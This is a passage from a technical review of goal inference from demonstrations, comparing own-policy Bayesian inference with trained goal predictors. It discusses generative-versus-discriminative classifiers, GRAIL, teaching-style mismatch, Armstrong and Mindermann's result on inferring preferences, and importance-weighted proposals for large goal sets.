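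The most useful missing control is a predictor trained on the learner's own attempts. Practice produces hundreds of thousands of these, each with a known goal. As the previous section explained, an ideal predictor trained on them would output the same posterior as own-policy inference. If a real one scored about 69% where the LSTM scored 46%, the practice data would account for the pragmatic learner's lead. A much lower score would mean that more of the lead comes from the explicit calculation with the policy. Such a predictor could also continue training on the teacher's labelled demonstrations and learn habits of the teacher that the learner doesn't share.

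Another useful control would be to test own-policy inference in a learner that had never seen a demonstration. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained such a learner through practice alone, but they report only how well it reached goals. Its inference accuracy would show how much this method needs demonstrations.

### Why the gap should shrink with more data

A lead that shrinks as data accumulates fits a well-known result about generative and discriminative classifiers. A generative classifier models what the inputs look like for each class and then applies Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier learns to predict the class directly from the input. If goals are the classes and demonstrations are the inputs, own-policy inference is generative and a goal predictor is discriminative.

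Around 2000, most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that it makes no sense to solve a harder, more general problem as a step toward the one you care about. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that generative classifiers, which do solve the harder problem, can still be better when examples are scarce.

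They compared two simple methods on inputs with n features, for example n yes-or-no facts about a patient. Naive Bayes, the generative method, counts how often each feature occurs in each class, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent within a class. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, gives each feature a weight and adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels. Both methods choose from the same set of rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They differ only in how they set the weights and the threshold.

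With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best rule in the set that both methods choose from. Naive Bayes finds the rule that its independence assumption implies, which may be worse. But naive Bayes may get close to its final accuracy with a number of examples proportional to log n, where n is the number of input features, while logistic regression can need a number proportional to n.

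The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the probability that one observed frequency is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). For two classes there are 2n frequencies, so the probability that any of them is wrong by more than ε is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have:

m ≥ log(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this gives 335 examples per class for 10 features and 565 for 1,000 features, so a hundred times as many features requires only about 70% more examples.

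Accurate frequency estimates don't guarantee accurate classifications, because many small errors can add up and change the result. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that neither class is very rare and that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent. A fixed share of the features must carry information about the class, so that the evidence grows with the number of features, and the features can't be too strongly correlated. Under these conditions, the evidence in most cases favors one class strongly enough that small errors don't change the classification.

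They tested the prediction on 15 standard datasets. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up as more were added, often overtaking it. Most of the exceptions were small datasets that probably had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

Naive Bayes learns quickly because it assumes that features are independent within each class. Bradley Efron had earlier found a much smaller difference between the two approaches, using a generative model that also estimates how every pair of features varies together. Ng and Jordan point out that this model needs roughly n examples to work properly, where n is the number of features, so it can't learn much faster than logistic regression. A flexible generative model may therefore have little or no advantage when examples are few.

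### Tests with neural networks

More recent studies have found the same pattern in some settings but not in others. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory from two classes to many and compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on features from seven pretrained image networks, using two datasets for each. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in all 14 cases, but it was ahead on small samples and behind on large ones in only about half. A method can approach its final accuracy quickly and still never be ahead if that accuracy is low.

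*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) is closer to the block experiment because it used LSTMs. The generative versions did better with little data, but the discriminative ones became more accurate as the data increased.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets, using anywhere from 128 examples to the full data. One of their generative classifiers works much like own-policy inference, with words in place of actions. For each candidate label, it adds up the log probabilities of the words that follow that label.

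With 12-layer networks, this classifier and another generative one beat the discriminative classifier when examples were few, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. With one-layer networks, every method performed close to chance with few examples, and only the discriminative classifier improved much with more. The generative classifiers' advantage thus depended on a network large enough to model the text.

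When the network was large and data was plentiful, a masked language model did better than both of the usual candidates. It learns to fill in missing words and treats the label as one of them. Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative" because it models parts of the text as well as the label but never computes a full likelihood.

Discriminative methods may not always do better when data is plentiful. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative and discriminative classifiers on the full training sets of five image and text benchmarks. On test data that resembled the training data, the generative classifier was the most accurate on three of the five. It scored 96.8% on bird photographs, compared with 88.8% for a standard discriminative classifier, but only 79.8% on online comments, compared with 90.6%.

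Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each method has to learn. Once a discriminative classifier finds a cue that predicts most of the labels, such as the background of a bird photograph, learning anything else does little to reduce its training error. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it keeps learning about the bird. A goal predictor could rely on similar shortcuts, as the network in the earlier *AGENT* experiments seems to have done.

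A different training loss may also improve the predictor without a separate model of behaviour. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) introduces one that brings the generative principle into an ordinary discriminative classifier. This loss is meant for tasks with a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples per class, close to the range in the block experiment. A plain LSTM trained with ordinary methods is therefore a fairly weak representative of trained predictors.

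### Where the analogy with classifiers breaks down

These studies all gave the competing classifiers the same labelled examples. In the block experiment, however, the policy learns mostly from practice, so the number of demonstrations doesn't measure how much data own-policy inference has used. The policy is also a flexible neural network that makes no assumption as restrictive as that of naive Bayes. Own-policy inference's advantage with few demonstrations therefore probably comes more from the 24 million steps of practice than from the logarithmic scaling that Ng and Jordan found for naive Bayes.

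In the long run, the accuracy of naive Bayes depends on how badly its independence assumption fails, while the accuracy of own-policy inference depends on how closely the learner acts like the teacher. More demonstrations can improve own-policy inference because the learner trains on them. With enough data, a good predictor should approach the teacher's own accuracy of about 83% or 96%, however the learner acts. It should therefore eventually overtake own-policy inference if the learner's habits still differ from the teacher's. The scores of 82.0% and 84.7% with 1,000 pedagogical demonstrations per goal suggest that this may not take many more demonstrations. The naive teacher's results don't suggest this, since the predictor barely improved after 500.

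To match Ng and Jordan's comparison more closely, one would train a model of the teacher's policy on the labelled demonstrations, then compare Bayesian inference using that model with a goal predictor trained on the same data. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) uses this kind of model for games with several players. A network learns from the other players' recorded states, actions and goals, and its action probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

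When the block learner trained on demonstrations alone, it inferred only 5.3% of goals, while the predictor inferred 46.2%, apparently from the same number of demonstrations. This doesn't show which method does better with a given number of demonstrations, because the learner had discarded nearly all of its data after guessing wrongly.

### Self Other-Modeling

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence from another setting. Its method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), is for games in which each player has a hidden goal and would benefit from knowing the other's. A player gets no labelled demonstrations of the other player's behaviour, so it has to infer that player's goal from the moves it sees during a single game.

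Each player has a network that takes the state of the game, the player's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs probabilities for its next action. To interpret the other player, it uses the same network with the roles swapped. After each move by the other player, it does the following:

1. It gives the network the other player's position, its current estimate z of the other player's goal, and its own goal in the place where the other player's estimate of it would go.
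2. It compares the predicted action probabilities with the action a that the other player took, using the loss −log π(a|s,z).
3. It works out how a small change in z would reduce this loss and adjusts z accordingly, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. It repeats this, usually ten times, and uses the most likely goal in z to choose its own next move.

The estimate starts the same for every goal and carries over from move to move. The goals are discrete, so the method uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to make the choice of a goal continuous. The method updates the weights only at the end of each game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

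This form of own-policy inference searches for a goal that makes the observed actions likely, and doesn't compute a posterior. The games have only three to five possible goals, so scoring every goal with Bayes' rule would probably have taken less computation than ten rounds of adjustment, and it would also have shown how sure the player should be. The first step also simplifies by treating the other player as if it already knew the observer's goal.

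Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three alternatives. One had no model of the other player. Another had an extra output that predicted the other player's next action. The third used a separate network to predict that action and passed the network's internal state to the policy. They also trained a player that was told the other's true goal, as an upper bound on performance.

In the coin game, two partners, each with a colour, collect coins of three colours on a grid. They share a reward for coins of either partner's colour and a penalty for coins of the third. SOM earned more than all three alternatives and collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the penalised one. The players with action predictors correctly predicted about half of their partner's moves but collected the two kinds of coin equally often, so they evidently didn't learn what their partner wanted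 by predicting its moves.

In the recipe game, each player needs three items for its recipe, and there are enough for only one player to finish. SOM won about 75 to 80% of its games against each of the three alternatives, which won 15 to 20%. The player that knew its opponent's true recipe beat SOM by a large margin, so better inference would still have helped.

Across the three games, SOM inferred the other player's goal in about 60 to 80% of cases, counting only estimates that stayed correct until the end. This is less impressive than it sounds in the recipe game, because opponents always get overlapping recipes and each of the four recipes overlaps with only two others. If the two players' recipes always differ, a player that knew the overlap rule could guess correctly half the time.

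When SOM inferred the right goal in the coin and recipe games, it settled on that goal within the first five steps 80% of the time. A few moves from one game is far less data than the 3,500 demonstrations in the block experiment. But SOM needed a lot of training first. In the coin game, it began to distinguish useful coins from penalised ones only after about two million training epochs.

The separate network in the comparison predicts actions and doesn't output a goal, so these results don't show that own-policy inference beats a goal predictor. SOM differs from that network both in estimating the goal explicitly and in using its own policy to do so. Comparing SOM with a separate network trained to output the other player's goal would have shown which difference matters more.

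SOM was only slightly ahead in the third game, where one player has to stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. A policy that always runs for its own goal is little help in predicting how a partner on the switch would behave, so SOM had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to interpret the other player. It also inferred the goal later in the game, which left less time to use that inference.

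## When the teacher acts differently from the learner

Own-policy inference assumes that the teacher acts as the learner would if it had the teacher's goal. The block experiment of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues nearly guaranteed this, because the teacher and learner had the same kind of arm and much the same training. A separate model of the teacher matters more when the teacher is a person or a different kind of robot.

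The learner doesn't have to match the teacher exactly. Write π_T for the teacher's policy and π_L for the learner's. If the true goal is g, a step taken in state s changes the log odds of g against a rival goal g′ by this much on average:

KL(π_T(·|s,g) ‖ π_L(·|s,g′)) − KL(π_T(·|s,g) ‖ π_L(·|s,g))

Each KL term measures how badly one of the learner's policies predicts the teacher's actions. The evidence favors the right goal as long as the learner's policy for that goal predicts the teacher better than its policy for any other goal. A quirk in the teacher's behavior does not affect the comparison between goals if it is equally unlikely under all of the learner's policies.

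Some differences therefore do more harm than others. For an untrained learner, the two terms are nearly equal, so it can do little better than guess. A teacher's unsteady hand mostly weakens the evidence, because a slip is about as likely to suggest one goal as another. Differences in body or dynamics can be more misleading. A robot that can't lift a pear can't easily infer why someone would reach for one from above, and a learner trained on a dry floor may mistake a teacher's early braking on a slippery floor for stopping at a nearer goal. Habits and systematic biases often do the most harm, because they can differ from goal to goal and recur at every step.

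### A habit that reverses the inferred goal

*GRAIL* gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, east then north or north then east, but the person consistently goes north first because that route passes through a park. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work. An observer who assumes only that people walk efficiently can't tell, because going east is efficient for both destinations.

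Own-policy inference can do worse than this because the learner has its own habits. Suppose the learner usually starts east when going to the grocery and more often starts south when going to work. The table shows, with invented figures and equal priors, what the learner would infer from seeing the person start east.

| Policy used for the likelihood | Starts east for the grocery | Starts east for work | Posterior for work |
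|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| The walker's real habits | 5% | 95% | 95% |

The learner thinks the grocery is twice as likely as work, when work is actually 19 times as likely as the grocery. Watching for longer makes this worse at first. If the walker reaches two more corners with the same choice and keeps going east, the learner's probability for the grocery rises to 89%. The learner's estimate will recover only when the walker turns south. The noise floor and temperature described earlier don't help, since the grocery remains the most likely goal with either one.

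The habit is useful evidence, however, to an observer who knows about it. Without it, the observer could infer little about the destination from the first move east. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example. A rational agent would move away from a hole regardless of where the larger reward was, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals where it is.

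### GRAIL: learning the likelihood from the teacher

*GRAIL* offers an alternative to own-policy inference and goal predictors. For each candidate goal, it trains a separate policy to imitate the teacher's demonstrations of that goal. It then scores a new trajectory with every policy and picks the goal whose policy gives the best score. Own-policy inference also compares goals using a model of behaviour, but it uses the learner's policy instead of policies trained on the teacher's demonstrations. *GRAIL* needs demonstrations with known goals, as does a goal predictor trained on the teacher.

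The score for goal g is the average squared difference between the action its policy predicts and the action the teacher took, with a minus sign:

score(g) = −(1/T) · Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here T is the number of observed steps. This isn't a true likelihood, but it ranks goals in the same order as a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for every goal. It also compares each action with a single prediction, and no single prediction fits a teacher who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half.

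GRAIL was tested with three ways of training the policies. The first was behavioural cloning (BC), which ruined goal inference in the block experiment, but here it trains with known goals. GAIL trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the teacher's. AIRL does the same but also learns a reward function.

The first test modeled the walker's habit in a 9×9 grid world with two goals. The teacher always went north then east to one goal and east then south to the other. Given the first 20 to 40% of a trajectory, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score (the F-score used earlier). The baseline, GRAQL, learns its table of action values by Q-learning and compares the resulting policies with the observed actions. Its F1 score stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5.

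The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who knows the teacher's habit can tell the goal from its first move. The baseline's score is also surprisingly low, and the teacher's bias alone doesn't explain the whole gap. Going north wastes time if the goal is the southern one, so an observer with accurate action values should identify the goal on every northward trip. If it guessed on the eastward trips, it would be right 75% of the time overall, for an F1 score of about 0.73. GRAQL's values may have been inaccurate for routes it rarely tried, or it may have broken ties the same way every time.

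In the next test, the teacher made needless turns before every action but kept to the same path. The table gives the average F1 score over ten tasks for this behaviour and for efficient behaviour.

| Teacher's behaviour | Goals | Part observed | GRAQL | GRAIL (BC) | GRAIL (GAIL) | GRAIL (AIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Needless turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
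| Needless turns | 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Efficient | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Efficient | 4 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Efficient | 4 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
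| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

When the teacher is efficient, GRAQL scores higher than GRAIL with two and four goals, and higher than GRAIL's cloning version with six. This makes sense because GRAQL's assumption of an efficient teacher is correct here, while GRAIL has to estimate the teacher's behaviour from seven demonstrations per goal. When the teacher makes needless turns and there are six goals, all three versions of GRAIL score 0.1 to 0.3 higher than GRAQL. Differences below about 0.1 mean little, because the scores of GRAQL and the cloning version typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 from task to task.

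The needless turns hurt GRAQL less than the route habit did, at least with two goals. This fits the formula at the start of this section, because the turns were the same whatever the goal.

The last test used a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, and the recogniser received only 2% of each trajectory. The baseline was DRACO, which two of GRAIL's three developers had helped create. The cloning version did best at every level of noise in the arm's actions, with an F1 score up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. With no added noise, all three versions beat DRACO.

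Cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal in the grid world, compared with 300 seconds for GRAQL. But GRAIL needs labelled demonstrations of every candidate goal, and in the experiments the teacher and the environment stayed the same between training and testing. The biases were also artificial, and a person who takes the park route only in good weather would be a harder test.

### Mistaking how the teacher is teaching

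A learner can also be wrong about whether the teacher is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they simply do the task and pedagogic if they choose actions that inform the robot. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and must work out whether walking on the grass is too. If both are allowed, a literal person chooses each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with equal priors and sees someone use the pavement. It gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and 0 if it assumes the person is pedagogic. Wrongly assuming the person is literal leaves the robot unsure when it could have ruled the grass out, and the opposite mistake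 makes it certain without good reason.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and robot share the same payoff U, the four combinations rank as follows:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

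The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it isn't necessarily better on average. Part of the gap between the two mismatched pairs comes from the person, because a pedagogic person is easier to learn from. Suppose the pedagogic robot's payoff were 1 with a pedagogic person and 0.65 with a literal person, and the literal robot's payoffs were 0.8 and 0.7. If half of all people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot would average 0.825 and the literal robot 0.75.

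The human data are stronger evidence for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment described earlier. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't significant.

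This was a failure of the model of teaching, since the pedagogic robot did better when simulated people followed it exactly. One reason is that the model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a population, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

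A more accurate model of people didn't fix this. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's actions far better than either alone, but a robot using the mixture inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan illustrate how this can happen with nine recorded actions, three from people with goal A and six from people with goal B. One action in three is ambiguous for each goal, and the rest are clear. A model with exactly these frequencies makes the data four times as probable as a model that doubles the rate of ambiguous actions for goal B. Yet with equal priors, the first model gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. (The paper has one factor of 2/3 too many in the second figure, which would reverse the result.)

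The example depends on a prior that is wrong because goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data. The second model's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, the first model would also reach 0.148. Still, no real model is exactly right, and a model can predict actions better by capturing details that have nothing to do with the goal. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to maximise the probability of the true goals instead, which is what minimising a goal predictor's cross-entropy loss already does.

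Another approach is to infer the teaching style along with the goal. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, keep a joint probability for each goal g and style φ:

P(g,φ|d) ∝ P(g,φ) · ∏ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g,φ)

In one simulation, a robot had to learn which screws count as short from a person who pointed at one short screw at a time. Some people tended to pick the longest of the short screws, and others picked at random. After one example, a robot using the joint method did no better than one that averaged over the two styles. With more examples from the same person, it learned the person's style and made fewer mistakes than a robot that assumed either style, even when it started with the wrong prior.

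The joint method also lost less reward than two fixed assumptions in a grid world where styles varied along a continuous scale. But both fixed assumptions were at the extremes of the scale, so a robot that assumed the middle might have come closer to the joint method's performance. All the users were simulated, and Milli and Dragan's results suggest that real people may not fit any style on the list.

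### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

If the learner doesn't know how the teacher plans, it can't infer both the goal and the planning without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

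Every reward function belongs to some such pair, since a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Other pairs are just as unhelpful:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what we think, and always picks the worst action for getting it.

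Observing the person in more environments often reduces the earlier ambiguity, in which many rewards make the same policy optimal. It does not necessarily reduce this one, because each of these explanations can account for any behaviour in any environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone. The three unhelpful pairs are hardly longer than this minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The proofs hold for any "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture,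 with informal arguments, that a realistic account is longer, since it would have to include facts such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

A short list of goals excludes some of these explanations, since "wants nothing" isn't on it. But a teacher who wants blue near red could still systematically act like someone who wants blue near green. Own-policy inference excludes this by assuming that the teacher plans like the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation. They point out that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

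### Known goals and declared limits on error

One reply is to tell the observer some of the goals. If a person is asked to fetch milk, an observer can see how that person pursues a known goal and use what it learns when the goal is unknown. GRAIL does this separately for each goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the known goals add information that the behaviour didn't contain, and the observer also has to assume that the person plans the same way on other occasions.

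*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested a more general version, in which a neural network learns the demonstrator's planning algorithm. This led to better reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network could only approximate planning, which hurt inference much more than learning the bias helped. The paper recommends combining data with what is known about human biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the trade-off may have changed.

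A different reply is to assume only that the demonstrator isn't too bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a limit εₖ on how much reward each demonstrator k loses compared with the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward function r that satisfies:

V\*(r) − Vₖ(r) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

V\*(r) is the most that anyone could earn under reward r, and Vₖ(r) is what demonstrator k would earn. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set.

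A tight enough limit excludes someone who always does the worst thing, but it doesn't exclude a constant reward, under which every behaviour is equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be bad. Both the limits and the baseline are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but weaker than a full model of how people plan.

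In one experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked past the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favours common behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators mistakenly walked past any given portal.

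A similar pattern appeared with a language model learning from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned score was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

The method depends on someone knowing the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown. The method also ignores habits that don't lower the teacher's reward. Setting off east is not a mistake whether the walker is going to the grocery or the workplace, so both goals stay in the set.

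### When the environment changes

Even a learner that infers the teacher's goal correctly may have to act under different physical conditions. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) studied this problem with behaviour foundation models, which learn a large family of policies in advance. To infer a task, the system searches this family for the policy that best imitates a few demonstrations.

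Small changes in dynamics can greatly change which states a policy visits. Agrawal and colleagues show that if each transition probability distribution changes by at most ε, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in different states can change by up to γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a 1% change in every transition could move up to 99% of that time to other states.

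The robust method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case imitation error. The lighter version allows any shift in the demonstrator's states up to a set size. The heavier version allows only shifts that a change in the dynamics could produce, so it is less pessimistic.

They tested both versions on simulated two-legged, four-legged and cheetah-like robots, with changes such as heavier bodies, stiffer joints and weaker motors. Performance fell the most with standard inference as the changes grew. The heavier version generally did best, and the lighter one came in between. Inference took 1 minute with the standard method, 5 with the lighter version and 10 with the heavier one. Allowing for larger changes slightly reduced performance when nothing had changed. The advantage was consistent only with enough pretraining data. On one task, it was clear with a million recorded transitions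 but not with 100,000.

These results measure the robot's performance, so they don't show whether it identified the task more accurately. The demonstrations also came from the same pretrained model in the original environment, so the teacher and learner hardly differed. The study supports planning for changes that happen after the demonstration, but it doesn't test a learner watching a teacher whose body or surroundings already differ from its own.

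### Does a goal predictor avoid the problem?

As with the teacher who circles the table, whether a trained predictor infers the right goal depends on whose behaviour it learned from. A predictor trained on the walker's labelled trips can learn that going east means going to work, while one trained on the learner's attempts will make the same mistake as own-policy inference.

A predictor trained on many teachers falls in between. If half of them take the park route and the predictor is given only the current trip, its answer will suit the average teacher. To do better, it needs earlier trips by the same person, which ToMnet's character net takes as input. Even then, it can recognise only habits similar to those in its training data.

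Labels can also be unreliable. A teacher can reliably say which block they meant to move, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A predictor trained on such answers will learn to reproduce them, along with any errors.

There is little direct evidence on which method works best when the teacher acts differently from the learner. The block experiment gave the predictor the teacher's labelled demonstrations, but the teacher and learner were so alike that these gave it only a small advantage. GRAIL's experiments included biased teachers but no goal predictor. The obvious next experiment is to give GRAIL and a goal predictor the same labelled demonstrations from a biased teacher, and compare both with a learner that uses its own policy to infer the goal. With only seven demonstrations per goal, as in GRAIL's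 grid world, the predictor might do poorly because it had too little data, even though its assumptions were sound.

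## Goal sets too large to check one by one

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues concede that the goal predictor would still be viable with infinitely many goals, whereas own-policy inference would not be straightforward to apply. They don't explain why, or test either method on such a problem. A large goal set causes three problems for own-policy inference, and a predictor doesn't avoid all of them.

The most obvious problem is the amount of computation, because the learner has to score every goal. This is manageable with 35 goals, but the number of goals grows quickly when each goal has several parts. Describing three blocks takes nine yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together or stacked, while describing ten blocks takes 135. Each extra fact can double the number of combinations, so 135 facts have about 4 × 10⁴⁰. Most of these are physically impossible, but ten blocks can still form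 towers in about 59 million ways. Scoring all of these arrangements would take almost six billion policy evaluations for a 100-step demonstration, compared with 3,500 for the 35 three-block goals.

The learner also needs a prior whose probabilities add up to one. Infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, so a prior over an infinite set has to favour some goals over others. It could give half the probability to goals with one part, a quarter to goals with two parts, and so on. A uniform prior is possible for a large finite set, but it can be unreasonable. Only 90 of the 59 million tower arrangements have one block on top of another and the rest on the table, so a uniform prior would give these simple goals a combined probability of about 1 in 650,000.

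Finally, the teacher may have a goal that the learner has never practised. The block learner's list contains only goals it has achieved. Its policy may accept a new goal as input, but the action probabilities could be meaningless. The learner can't score a goal that it has no way to represent.

A predictor that outputs a goal in parts doesn't have to list every combination, and it gets its prior from its training examples. This makes it a viable approach to large goal sets, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it can still fail on goals unlike those examples.

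### Proposing goals and weighting them

A learner can reduce the cost by scoring only a few promising goals. It draws candidates from a proposal distribution q(g|d), a cheap source of guesses based on the demonstration, and gives each one an importance weight:

w(g) = P(g) · π(d|g) / q(g|d)

As before, π(d|g) is the product of the policy's action probabilities. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives an estimate of the posterior.

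Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has put a blue block on a green one and is reaching for a red one. The learner draws ten proposals, and their frequencies happen to match the proposal probabilities exactly.

| Candidate goal | Times proposed | Prior | Likelihood | Proposal probability | Weight per proposal | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-block tower | 6 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.00005 | 15% |
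| Three-block tower | 3 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 0.00027 | 40% |
| Four-block tower | 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.00090 | 45% |

The two-block tower comes up most often because it is the easiest to think of, but it doesn't explain the reach for the red block. Dividing by q stops a goal from gaining probability just because it came up often. Without the division, the two-block tower would get 35% and the four-block tower only 18%. A learner that scores each distinct candidate only once doesn't need to divide by q.

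The four-block tower has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten draws. If it is missing, the learner gives 73% to the three-block tower, 27% to the two-block tower and nothing to the four-block tower, which is the best explanation. The weights can correct for a goal being drawn too often, but the learner can't infer a goal that was never drawn. The learner may not notice the omission, since the shares always add up to 100%. One warning sign is that the demonstration is much less likely under every candidate goal than the learner's own successful attempts usually are.

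A neural goal predictor can serve as q, which combines the two methods that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared as alternatives. The predictor supplies a short list of goals, and the learner uses its policy to check how well each one explains the demonstration. If the predictor is overconfident, the weights will correct for it, provided that every plausible goal has some probability of being proposed. The learner can ensure this by drawing a tenth of its proposals from the prior. But this does little to prevent it from missing rare goals, because a goal with a prior probability of one in a million would still take about ten million draws to come up.

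The combination also keeps the main weakness of own-policy inference. With enough draws, the answer depends only on the policy and the prior, whatever the predictor has learned about the teacher. In the earlier example of the walker heading east, weighting by the learner's own policy would lower a well-trained predictor's 95% for work to 33%. When the teacher's habits are known to differ from the learner's, it would make more sense to use a policy trained on the teacher's demonstrations, as *GRAIL* does, or to trust the predictor.

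### Guessing a word from stacked blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses proposals and weights to model how people infer goals without a list of options. In its task, Block Words, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word being spelled. It can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. With 9 to 11 blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

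Their model is a particle filter, which keeps a short list of weighted candidates and updates it as new evidence arrives. After each action, it does the following:

1. It proposes N new words that would complete a partly built one.
2. It plans how someone would spell each new word and uses the plans to score all the actions so far. The word's weight is its prior times this score, divided by its proposal probability.
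3. For each word already on the list, it multiplies the weight by the probability of the latest action.
4. It draws N words from the combined list in proportion to their weights.
5. It merges duplicates and adds up their weights.

The proposals come from a model of letter sequences, which first tries to complete the tower that the last action added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model allows for the possibility that the person moved a block to reach one underneath.

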